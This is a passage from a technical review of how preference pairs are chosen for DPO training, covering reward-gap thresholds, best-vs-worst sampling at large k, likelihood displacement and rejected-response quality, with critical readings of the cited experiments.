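At η = 0.85, only 2.6% of possible pairs pass the threshold, compared with 43% in the eight-response example, so real scores lie much closer together than the example's. If scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread for every prompt, a 2.6% pass rate would imply a standard deviation of about 0.55. The expected gap between the best and worst of sixteen responses would then be about 1.9, just above the threshold.

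But no single spread fits all three counts, because there are too many pairs with very wide gaps. This suggests that a minority of prompts, or a minority of responses that are unusually poor, supply many of the pairs.

On WebGPT, they tested both reward models:

| Method | Reward model | Training examples | Share of all possible pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original human-labelled pairs | – | 12,193 | – | 5.14 | 65.6% |
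| Fine-tuning on the best response | Narrow | 12,193 | – | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| PPO | Narrow | – | – | 4.95 | 65.2% |
| DPO, best-vs-random | Narrow | 12,193 | 0.8% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| DPO, best-vs-worst | Narrow | 12,193 | 0.8% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | Narrow | 3,449 | 0.2% | 5.13 | 68.9% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | Narrow | 11,458 | 0.8% | 5.24 | 72.3% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | Narrow | 29,698 | 2.0% | 5.31 | 72.9% |
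| Fine-tuning on the best response | Broad | 12,193 | – | 5.23 | 71.0% |
| PPO | Broad | – | – | 5.11 | 69.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | Broad | 12,611 | 0.9% | 5.35 | 71.9% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | Broad | 33,755 | 2.3% | 5.35 | 74.9% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | Broad | 70,510 | 4.8% | 5.20 | 67.6% |

### How much of this is noise

Khaki and colleagues conclude that RS-DPO consistently outperforms the other methods. But with 300 questions, each AlpacaEval result has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3.6 points, so a difference would have to be roughly seven points to be unlikely by chance. All the models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect smaller differences, but the paper doesn't report one.

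On HH-RLHF, RS-DPO beat best-vs-worst by 1.3, 1.7 and 7.2 points at the three thresholds. Only the 7.2-point gain is large enough to count, and it is the best of three RS-DPO runs compared with a single baseline run. On WebGPT with the same reward model, the threshold that produced this gain gave the worst of the three RS-DPO results, 7.4 points below the result at η = 0.85. The paper has no best-vs-worst run with the broad reward model on WebGPT, so half of the comparison with the strongest baseline is missing.

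The experiment on τ allows a rough check on run-to-run variation. When its results are combined with the others and sorted by raw gap, the HH-RLHF runs form a single series:

| η | τ | Gap threshold | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.56 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.9% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
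| 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.91 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2 | 2.08 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |

The training sets for the first two runs differ by only 142 pairs out of almost 64,000, yet the AlpacaEval results differ by 2.3 points. That difference is larger than RS-DPO's lead over best-vs-worst at the two stricter thresholds. One repeated run isn't enough to estimate the variation precisely, but it shows that differences of this size can arise with almost no change in the data.

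The runs taken together are stronger evidence than any one comparison. The three runs with the most pairs average 78.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.0% for the three with the fewest, but MT-Bench scores show no such trend.

Even if lower thresholds do help on HH-RLHF, the cause is unclear because they also lengthen training. Every run made four passes through its data in batches of 64, which comes to about 640 updates for best-vs-worst, 800 for RS-DPO at η = 0.90 and 4,000 at η = 0.80. Khaki and colleagues credit the wider variety of pairs, but the extra updates could also explain any improvement.

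In an appendix, Khaki and colleagues try to control for the number of pairs by randomly cutting the η = 0.90 sets to an average of one pair per prompt and training again. The HH-RLHF run then scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, down from 5.44 and almost level with best-vs-worst at 5.34. The WebGPT run stayed at 5.35, but the cut removed only 3% of its pairs. They conclude that sample size has no impact, but they did not test the sets with 30,000 to 70,000 pairs, where size could matter most, and did not report AlpacaEval for this control.

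RS-DPO's MT-Bench lead over best-vs-worst on HH-RLHF at η = 0.90 also comes entirely from the second turn, where RS-DPO scored 4.91 and best-vs-worst scored 4.61. On the first turn, best-vs-worst was ahead, 6.06 to 5.96.

The claim that RS-DPO tolerates a weaker reward model better than PPO has similar problems. Switching from the broad reward model to the narrow one lowered PPO's AlpacaEval score by 4.7 points and RS-DPO's by 2.6 at η = 0.85, a difference well within the noise. At η = 0.80, the switch raised RS-DPO's score by 5.3 points. PPO was also at a disadvantage because Khaki and colleagues had to store its policy and reward model in 8-bit precision to fit them into memory.

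In these experiments, every DPO run on the policy's own scored responses beat the SFT model by at least seven points on AlpacaEval. The experiments don't establish that keeping all pairs above a threshold is better than pairing only the best and worst responses.

### Later tests of the threshold

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested the effect of using all pairs to train an image-generating model. The model made four images per prompt, and DPO trained on all six pairs, only the pair with the widest reward gap, or only the pair with the narrowest. The widest-gap pairs gave the best results and the narrowest-gap pairs the worst. Using all six pairs, with no threshold, gave worse results than using the widest-gap pair alone but better results than using the narrowest.

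Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, varied the threshold itself, in experiments from 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, marked five of the policy's responses and one of its own from 0 to 6. Responses with at least 5 could be chosen, and each formed a pair with every response that scored lower by the required number of points. After three rounds of training, they measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o also as judge:

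| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average mark, chosen | Average mark, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82 while the win rate stayed within 2.4 points. The untrained model's win rate was 31.7%, so 1,815 pairs were enough for most of the gain. The minimum mark of 5 kept the quality of the chosen responses nearly constant across the sweep. Only the rejected responses got worse, so the flat win rate also fits Pan and colleagues' finding.

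The sweep includes no run without a threshold and only one run per setting. GPT-4o judged the results and also wrote more than a third of the chosen responses at the strictest setting, so the flat curve may not hold for pairs made only from a policy's own responses.

*COIG-P* (2025) chose the threshold for its Chinese preference dataset by training a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs from 1,000 prompts at several thresholds and testing each version on AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark. Performance generally rose up to a gap of 2.0 and then gradually declined, so the paper used 2.0 for the full dataset. A strict threshold leaves little training data when there are only 1,000 prompts, so the best value for the full dataset could be higher.

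### Why thresholds don't transfer

A threshold of 2.0 on a judge's marks has no fixed relation to a threshold of 2.0 on reward scores. Even two reward models trained in the same way can need different thresholds. Doubling all of a model's scores would not change its rankings, and therefore its accuracy, but with the eight example responses, η = 0.85 would then keep 20 pairs instead of 12.

Of the two reward models on WebGPT, the broad one keeps 33,755 pairs at η = 0.85 and the narrow one keeps 11,458. At η = 0.90, at least 72% of the prompts contribute no pair under the narrow model. Khaki and colleagues attribute the broad model's wider spread to its better ability to separate good responses from bad. That may be true, but longer training or a different scale can also widen the spread, and they do not report either model's accuracy.

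Using the same η for both models therefore means comparing them at very different amounts of data. The broad model at η = 0.90 and the narrow one at 0.85 keep similar numbers of pairs, 12,611 and 11,458, and their AlpacaEval results are 71.9% and 72.3%. At the next lower threshold for each, they keep 33,755 and 29,698 pairs, and the results are 74.9% and 72.9%. Neither difference between the models is larger than the noise.

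A given η would be comparable across reward models if they were *calibrated*. A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs for which it predicts an 85% preference, judges prefer the predicted response 85% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The same η would then require the same minimum predicted agreement from every calibrated model, although the models could still keep different numbers of pairs. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark, so a developer who picks an accurate model still has to check its calibration.

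The same reward model can also behave differently on new prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) set a threshold on individual scores that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. The same threshold kept between 26% and 35% in the other half, and between 46% and 60% on a related dataset, HelpSteer2, for five of six reward models. Thresholds on gaps should be more stable, since shifts shared by all responses to a prompt cancel. Khaki and colleagues' counts agree with this, as η = 0.85 with the broad reward model kept 2.6% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 2.3% on WebGPT.

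Changes in the policy can have a larger effect on the number of pairs. Tsai and colleagues trained the open-weight model Mistral 7B for three rounds with the same judge and pairing rule, using a different third of the prompts each time. The rule selected 63,978 pairs in the first round, 50,911 in the second and 27,261 in the third. As the policy's answers improve, fewer of them score far enough below the best one for the gap to pass a fixed threshold. The prompts may also have differed in difficulty between rounds.

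### Thresholds that adapt to the scores

Developers can remove the dependence on scale by measuring each gap against the spread of scores for its own prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects responses at set distances from the prompt's mean score, such as one or two standard deviations above and below. The example scores have a mean of 0.8, and the responses nearest to one standard deviation above and below it score 2.1 and −0.3. The method would select the same pair if all the scores were multiplied by ten.

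*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead sets its cutoffs as a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Responses within that distance of the highest score are candidates for the chosen response, and those within the same distance of the lowest are candidates for the rejected one. At 20%, the example has two candidates for the chosen response (2.9 and 2.1) and one for the rejected response (−2.4). To keep the policy's answers varied, the method picks the most unusual of the top candidates and the least unusual of the bottom ones. At 0%, it is the same as best-vs-worst.

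Ada-RS only partly adapts in this way. Ge and colleagues use the same β_rs for every prompt, so doubling the scores still makes the selection stricter.

Scaling by prompt treats every prompt as if its responses differed equally. This is a problem when sixteen answers are nearly identical and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors. Standardisation then enlarges those errors so that they look like real differences, whereas a fixed threshold would drop the prompt.

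Developers can instead fix the share of pairs to keep and derive the threshold from it. To keep about 1% of WebGPT pairs, they would set η near 0.90 for the broad reward model and near 0.85 for the narrow one. *ξ-DPO* (2026) applies the same idea to a margin inside the training loss, beyond which pairs count for less. For 99.9% of pairs to fall below the margin, it had to be 0.45 on data from Mistral and 0.90 on data from Llama 3. Fixing the share controls the amount of data but not its reliability, since a reward model that scored responses at random would keep just as many pairs.

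A developer can calibrate the threshold for reliability by collecting human labels for a sample of the policy's own pairs and finding the gap at which people agree with the reward model as often as required. About 200 labelled pairs with gaps near the threshold would be enough to estimate an agreement rate of 85% to within five percentage points.

*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) develops a more cautious form of DPO and uses a related procedure called conformal prediction. The procedure scores how badly the model's prediction fits each labelled comparison in a calibration set, then takes a high quantile of those scores as a cut-off. With 999 comparisons and a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. For a new pair, the procedure returns every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off, and this set includes the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

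A developer could turn this into a filter by keeping only pairs whose set contains a single outcome. But the 90% guarantee applies to all pairs, including those the filter discards. If the filter kept half of the pairs, up to 20% of those kept could be mislabelled without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the labelled comparisons and the new pairs to come from the same source. Most reward models learn from human comparisons of other models' responses, which would not meet that condition. Labels from one round of training may not meet it in the next.

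## Best against worst with hundreds of samples

Best-vs-worst doesn't require a threshold, but developers still have to decide how many responses to sample. Many use five and cite *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced a variant of DPO. For instance, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses best-vs-worst and cites *SimPO* as evidence that five samples are enough for significant gains.

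Meng and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and sampled five responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. They scored the responses with a reward model called PairRM and paired the best with the worst. DPO on these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 40.3%. They reported much better results with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. A later paper cites their win rate for DPO on the same model as 48.2%, apparently with ArmoRM. If so, the better reward model added about eight points with no change to the pairing rule.

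### From two samples to 400

That later paper is *Finding the Sweet Spot*, in which Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested what happens when k grows. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts and the temperature, and scored responses with ArmoRM. Two of their four starting models were the Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other two were the base versions of the same models, which they fine-tuned on example conversations themselves. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 23.8% before preference training in their evaluation, and best-vs-worst pairs gave these results:

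| Responses sampled (k) | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.73 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.64 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.49 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.94 | 42.0% |

The expected gaps assume normally distributed scores. Increasing the number of samples from two to five added 13 points, but increasing it another 80-fold, to 400, lost three points. Mistral 7B Instruct improved slightly before declining, the fine-tuned Mistral model declined, and the fine-tuned Llama model's results fluctuated without a clear trend.

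The evidence that raising k doesn't improve results is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse. AlpacaEval 2's standard error is a little under one point for models like these, so a three-point drop is unlikely to come from evaluation noise alone. But training runs also vary, and Xiao and colleagues report only one result for each setting. Their five-sample result is three points below the 48.2% they quote from Meng and colleagues for what seems to be the same recipe, so re-implementing the method changed the result about as much as raising k from 5 to 400.

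The drop also nearly disappears on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions. Best-vs-worst with 400 samples had a win rate of 34.5%, compared with 35.2% for the five-sample result quoted from Meng and colleagues.

### Seven points on the reward distribution

To find out which response in the pair was causing the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores (σ here is not the sigmoid function). They then picked seven responses for each prompt: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 kinds of pair, so they built 21 datasets, one for each kind, and trained all four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies.

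The best results came from choosing the response with the maximum reward, or one at μ + 2σ, and rejecting one at μ − 2σ. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ reached 48.18%, about three points above best against worst with five samples. Pairs of good responses did much worse, with 34.63% for μ + 2σ against μ + σ. None of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting the response at μ − 2σ is crucial. They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, and those results support a weaker claim:

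| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response is the maximum, rejecting an average response works almost as well as rejecting one at μ − 2σ. The win rate falls sharply only when the rejected response is the lowest or well above average. When the chosen response is at μ + 2σ, rejecting one at μ − 2σ has a clearer advantage over rejecting an average response, but the difference is still only four points.

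The minimum is also fairly close to μ − 2σ. In 200 draws from a normal distribution, the minimum lies at μ − 2.75σ on average, and about four or five draws fall below μ − 2σ, so the response nearest that point is about the fifth-lowest. Yet with 200 samples and the maximum as the chosen response, rejecting roughly the fifth-lowest response instead of the lowest raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. If this difference is real, the few lowest-scored responses must be unusual in some way.

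### Why the lowest loss did not give the best model

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six of the datasets, all of which used the maximum-reward response as the chosen one. The loss fell further when the reward gap was wider. It barely fell when the rejected response was the one at μ + 2σ, which they interpret as underfitting because the policy could hardly tell the two responses apart. It fell furthest for best-vs-worst, but other datasets produced better models, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

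Overfitting, in the usual sense of memorising training examples and doing badly on new ones, is unlikely here because each run made only one pass through the data. The loss on each pair was recorded before the policy had trained on it. The low loss therefore means that the policy quickly learned to separate the best responses from the worst, even on new pairs. This distinction may simply be easy to learn and do little to improve ordinary answers.

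In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues give a mathematical argument for overfitting. For large k, the highest and lowest of k normally distributed scores lie at about μ ± σ√(2 log k), so the reward gap is roughly

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$$

They put this reward gap into the DPO loss where the implicit gap belongs, and argue that the loss *saturates*, meaning it gets so close to zero that the policy no longer learns anything from the pair. But the implicit gap starts at zero for every pair. The substitution is easy to miss because the paper uses the letter r for both kinds of reward.

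The loss curves suggest that the policy separates pairs with wide reward gaps faster than others, so saturation could still happen later. But the width of the gap doesn't explain the win rates. The maximum of 400 samples against μ − 2σ scored 49.1% with an expected gap of 4.97σ, while best-vs-worst with 60 samples scored only 43.0% with a narrower expected gap of 4.64σ.

### The worst of five

Sampling hundreds of responses to locate μ − 2σ takes a lot of compute, so Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The chosen response is the best of all k, and the rejected response is the worst of five random samples. When k = 5, this is the same as best-vs-worst. As k grows, the chosen response improves while the quality of the rejected one stays the same on average.

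Under this rule, the win rate rose for all four models as k went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200. It also rose and then levelled off when a different reward model, Skywork, scored the responses. Scores on four academic benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, did not fall. But the headline comparison with Meng and colleagues, 49.1% against 48.2%, seems to come from a different rule, because its figures match the appendix result for the maximum against μ − 2σ with 400 samples.

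The worst of five normal draws lies at μ − 1.16σ on average and falls below μ − 2σ only 11% of the time, so it isn't the effective proxy for μ − 2σ that Xiao and colleagues describe. Choosing the worst of five usually rejects a response near μ − σ. This can still work well, because the 400-sample results hardly depend on where the rejected response lies between μ − 2σ and μ.

With few samples, aiming for μ − 2σ doesn't avoid the worst response. In the eight-response example, μ − 2σ is about −2.4, which is also the lowest score, so the rule returns the same pair as best-vs-worst. The worst of five random responses from this set also has that score in 62.5% of draws. More generally, the worst of five is the worst of all k responses with probability 5/k, which falls to 2.5% at k = 200.

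So the rule may work mainly because it seldom trains against the lowest-scored response in a large pool. Position on a normal curve can't fully explain the results, because the best and worst of 60 normal draws lie at μ ± 2.3σ on average, close to μ ± 2σ, yet best-against-worst pairs from 60 samples scored 43.0%, while pairs of μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ from 400 samples scored 50.7%. Xiao and colleagues note that real reward scores are often skewed or clustered. If a few responses per prompt score far below the rest, as −2.4 does in the example, the minimum is an outlier much more often than a normal curve predicts. Those responses could be broken, or the reward model could have misjudged them, but the paper doesn't describe what they contain. A larger k also concentrates the pairs on a narrower set of responses, which could limit what the policy learns even if every score were correct.

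### When the two responses are too similar

Pairs of high-scoring responses did badly for a different reason. With 400 samples, training on the maximum against μ + 2σ improved Llama 3 8B Instruct by less than five points. A weak training signal would explain this small gain, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that pairs of similar responses can also make a model worse.

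DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses *likelihood displacement*. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each response was a single *token*, which is a word or part of a word. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time. When "No" was chosen and "Never" rejected, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When "Sure" was chosen and "Yes" rejected, the probability of "Sure" in Llama 3 8B fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more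 likely included "No" and "Never".

The cause lies in how a model scores its next token. It computes a vector h from the text so far and has a learned vector W_z for every token z. The token's score is the inner product of the two, and a higher score means a higher probability. DPO moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, where W_w and W_l are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. This changes the score of each token z in proportion to

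$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

Suppose each vector were a single number for how negative a word is, with 1 for "No", 1.3 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If "No" is the chosen word and "Never" the rejected one, the difference W_w − W_l is −0.3. The update then changes the score of "No" by −0.3, that of "Never" by −0.39 and that of "Yes" by +0.3. "No" gains 0.09 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 0.69. This happens because "No" is slightly less negative than "Never", so the update pushes the model towards less negative words.

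For longer responses, similarity depends on the vectors that the model computes at every position. Razin and colleagues add these up for the chosen response to get H_w and for the rejected response to get H_l. They then define a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. To test this, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

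### How training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, PairRM chose between them. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

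After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Errors in PairRM's rankings don't seem to be the cause, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly increases the probability of the chosen response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again.

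These results support sampling more than two responses. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two independent samples are both refusals 81% of the time, five are all refusals 59% of the time, and twenty are all refusals only 12% of the time. With more samples, best-vs-worst selection is more likely to pair a refusal with an unsafe answer, provided that the reward model scores the unsafe answer lowest.

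But a small reward gap doesn't always mean a high CHES score, because very different answers can receive nearly equal rewards. Nearly identical answers can also have a large gap if they differ in a detail that matters. Xiao and colleagues did not report the probabilities of their chosen responses, so displacement is only a possible explanation for their weakest results. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general chat ability, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. Refusals are an exception, because displacement can shift probability from a refusal to an unsafe answer.

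For tasks with checkable answers, developers can check whether the two responses in a pair reach different answers. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes cleaning a set of 3,000 pairs for training a reasoning model. Many prompts were redundant, and some pairs had identical chosen and rejected responses. Removing duplicates and every pair whose responses reached the same final answer left 1,659 pairs. The same-answer filter would also discard pairs in which one response reasons correctly and the other reaches the right answer by luck.

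### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

Xiao and colleagues locate the problem with large k in the rejected response, whereas Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response matters more. To vary the two separately, Pan and colleagues collected responses to UltraFeedback prompts from several models and sorted them into five quality tiers for each prompt with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on pairs from different tiers and averaged three runs per setting:

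| Tier of the response that varies | Win rate as the rejected response, with the best tier chosen | Win rate as the chosen response, with the worst tier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen response moved the length-controlled win rate by eleven points, compared with three for changing the rejected response. Pan and colleagues also tested the quality of the chosen responses separately from the reward gap. They compared two datasets with gaps of about 3.5, and the one whose chosen responses scored 2.2 points higher on average produced a win rate 8.7 points higher. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by only 1.4 points.

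They also prove that the rejected response can become almost irrelevant. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh, ordinary samples from the policy as it trains. When β is small, DPO gives every pair about the same weight. The average push from the rejected responses is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

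The sum of all probabilities is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the pushes cancel. The remaining update is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. The pushes cancel only if the rejected responses are sampled without selection. Best-vs-worst picks the lowest-scored response, so its rejected responses still push the policy in a particular direction.

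Xiao and colleagues' results look different when sorted by reward gap. The following comparison uses Llama 3 8B Instruct and assumes normally distributed scores, which put the maximum of 400 at μ + 2.97σ:

| Pair | Chosen response | Reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 2 | μ + 0.56σ | 1.13σ | 31.9% |
| μ + 2σ and μ + σ | μ + 2σ | 1σ | 35.2% |
| Maximum and μ + 2σ | μ + 2.97σ | 0.97σ | 28.4% |
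| μ + 2σ and μ | μ + 2σ | 2σ | 46.8% |
| Maximum and μ + σ | μ + 2.97σ | 1.97σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ and μ − σ | μ + 2σ | 3σ | 48.4% |
| Maximum and μ | μ + 2.97σ | 2.97σ | 48.2% |

At a gap of about 1σ or 2σ, moving the chosen response from μ + 2σ to the maximum lowered the win rate. At a gap of 3σ, it made no difference. If the gap is fixed, raising the chosen response also raises the rejected one. A response at μ + 2σ is better than about 98% of what the policy writes. When the rejected response is that good, DPO trains the policy away from some of its best answers. Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy predicts this, since it lowers the probability of responses that are more common among the rejected than among the chosen.

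The two groups tested different ranges of quality. Pan and colleagues' tiers combine responses from several models, so improving the chosen response can add behavior that the policy rarely or never produces itself. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote both responses, and the best of hundreds may be only slightly better than one at μ + 2σ. A developer who samples heavily from a single policy has already gained most of the benefit of improving the chosen response, but can still lose several points by using the wrong response as the rejected one.

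### Rejected responses from smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present newer evidence that the rejected response matters in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by imitating GPT-4o solutions and then with DPO. The chosen responses for DPO were also GPT-4o solutions. Unit tests confirmed that all the chosen responses were correct and all the rejected ones were wrong. For each model size, they varied only the source of the rejected responses.

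Wrong answers usually come from the model being trained, on the theory that it learns most from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues found that wrong answers from smaller models worked better in all 18 combinations they tried. When they gradually replaced the 14-billion-parameter model's own wrong answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of attempts that passed the tests rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. Sampling from smaller models also took only an estimated 1% to 50% as much compute.

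They suggest that a strong model's wrong answers are often almost correct. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest one differs from the correct program in exactly the part that matters. A program that returns the largest number except when every number is negative is mostly correct, so training against it also pushes the model away from the correct part. This resembles the problem with similar pairs that Razin and colleagues described.

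Cai and colleagues tested the idea without changing the source. They took eight wrong answers per prompt from the same small model and favoured either the less or the more probable ones under the reference model, matching the selections on length and number of tests passed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, rejecting the less probable answers gave 63.1%, against 61.9% for the more probable ones.

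Cai and colleagues never varied the quality of the chosen response, so their experiments do not contradict Pan and colleagues' ranking of the chosen and rejected sides. The gain of three or four points from better rejected responses is similar to the three-point range that Pan and colleagues found, although the tasks and measures differ.

The results conflict with the idea that best-vs-worst fails at large k because training against improbable responses is harmful in itself, since the less probable answers did not do worse. But Cai and colleagues also replaced the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length, and for the three larger models this was hardly better than continuing to imitate the chosen responses. Wrong programs taken from other prompts did better than gibberish, even after the researchers had shuffled their code tokens. A rejected response therefore seems to need some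 connection to the task. If the lowest-scored of 400 responses is often broken text, best-vs-worst may lose much of the benefit of having a rejected response. Reading a sample of those responses would be a quick way to check how often they are broken.

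## What is learned from best-of-k pairs when the scorer makes no errors

Experiments with large k can't easily separate the effects of the pairing rule from those of reward-model errors. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) assume that a perfect scorer picks the best of k responses, and ask what a second reward model would learn from the resulting pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. Their answer is also relevant to DPO, which fits its implicit reward with the same loss.

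### Quantile, margin and connectivity

The *quantile* of a response, F, is the share of the sampling model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9. The *margin* between two responses is the difference in their learned rewards, not in their scores from the scorer. If the true margin is wide, the reward model can make a moderate estimation error and still rank the two responses correctly.

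*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs determine the margins on the pairs that matter later, called the test pairs. For two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, let Δf and Δg be their margins on a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

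If this is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test pairs. For example, a dataset that only pairs excellent answers with terrible ones gives little information about how to order two mediocre answers.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, an earlier paper, measured both quantities on real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback pairs:

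| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but gave better results than the two datasets with low connectivity. UltraFeedback did best with wide margins and fairly high connectivity, though it also had the advantage of matching the test data. Connectivity doesn't predict the order of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship.

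### The reward that the pairs teach

The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a separate random sample, independent of the k responses that supplied the chosen one. A response at quantile F is the best of k if the other k − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F^(k−1). Any of the k samples could be the best, so the distribution of chosen responses is

$$\pi_k(y|x) = k\,F^{\,k-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

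This formula treats scores as continuous, which is a good approximation when each individual response is rare.

Now suppose that the dataset contains a pair of responses y and y′. Either could have been the chosen one. The odds that it was y are π_k(y)π_ref(y′) to π_k(y′)π_ref(y), so the log-odds are the difference between log(π_k/π_ref) at y and at y′. The Bradley-Terry formula also makes log-odds a difference of rewards, so it fits these pairs exactly, and the learned reward is

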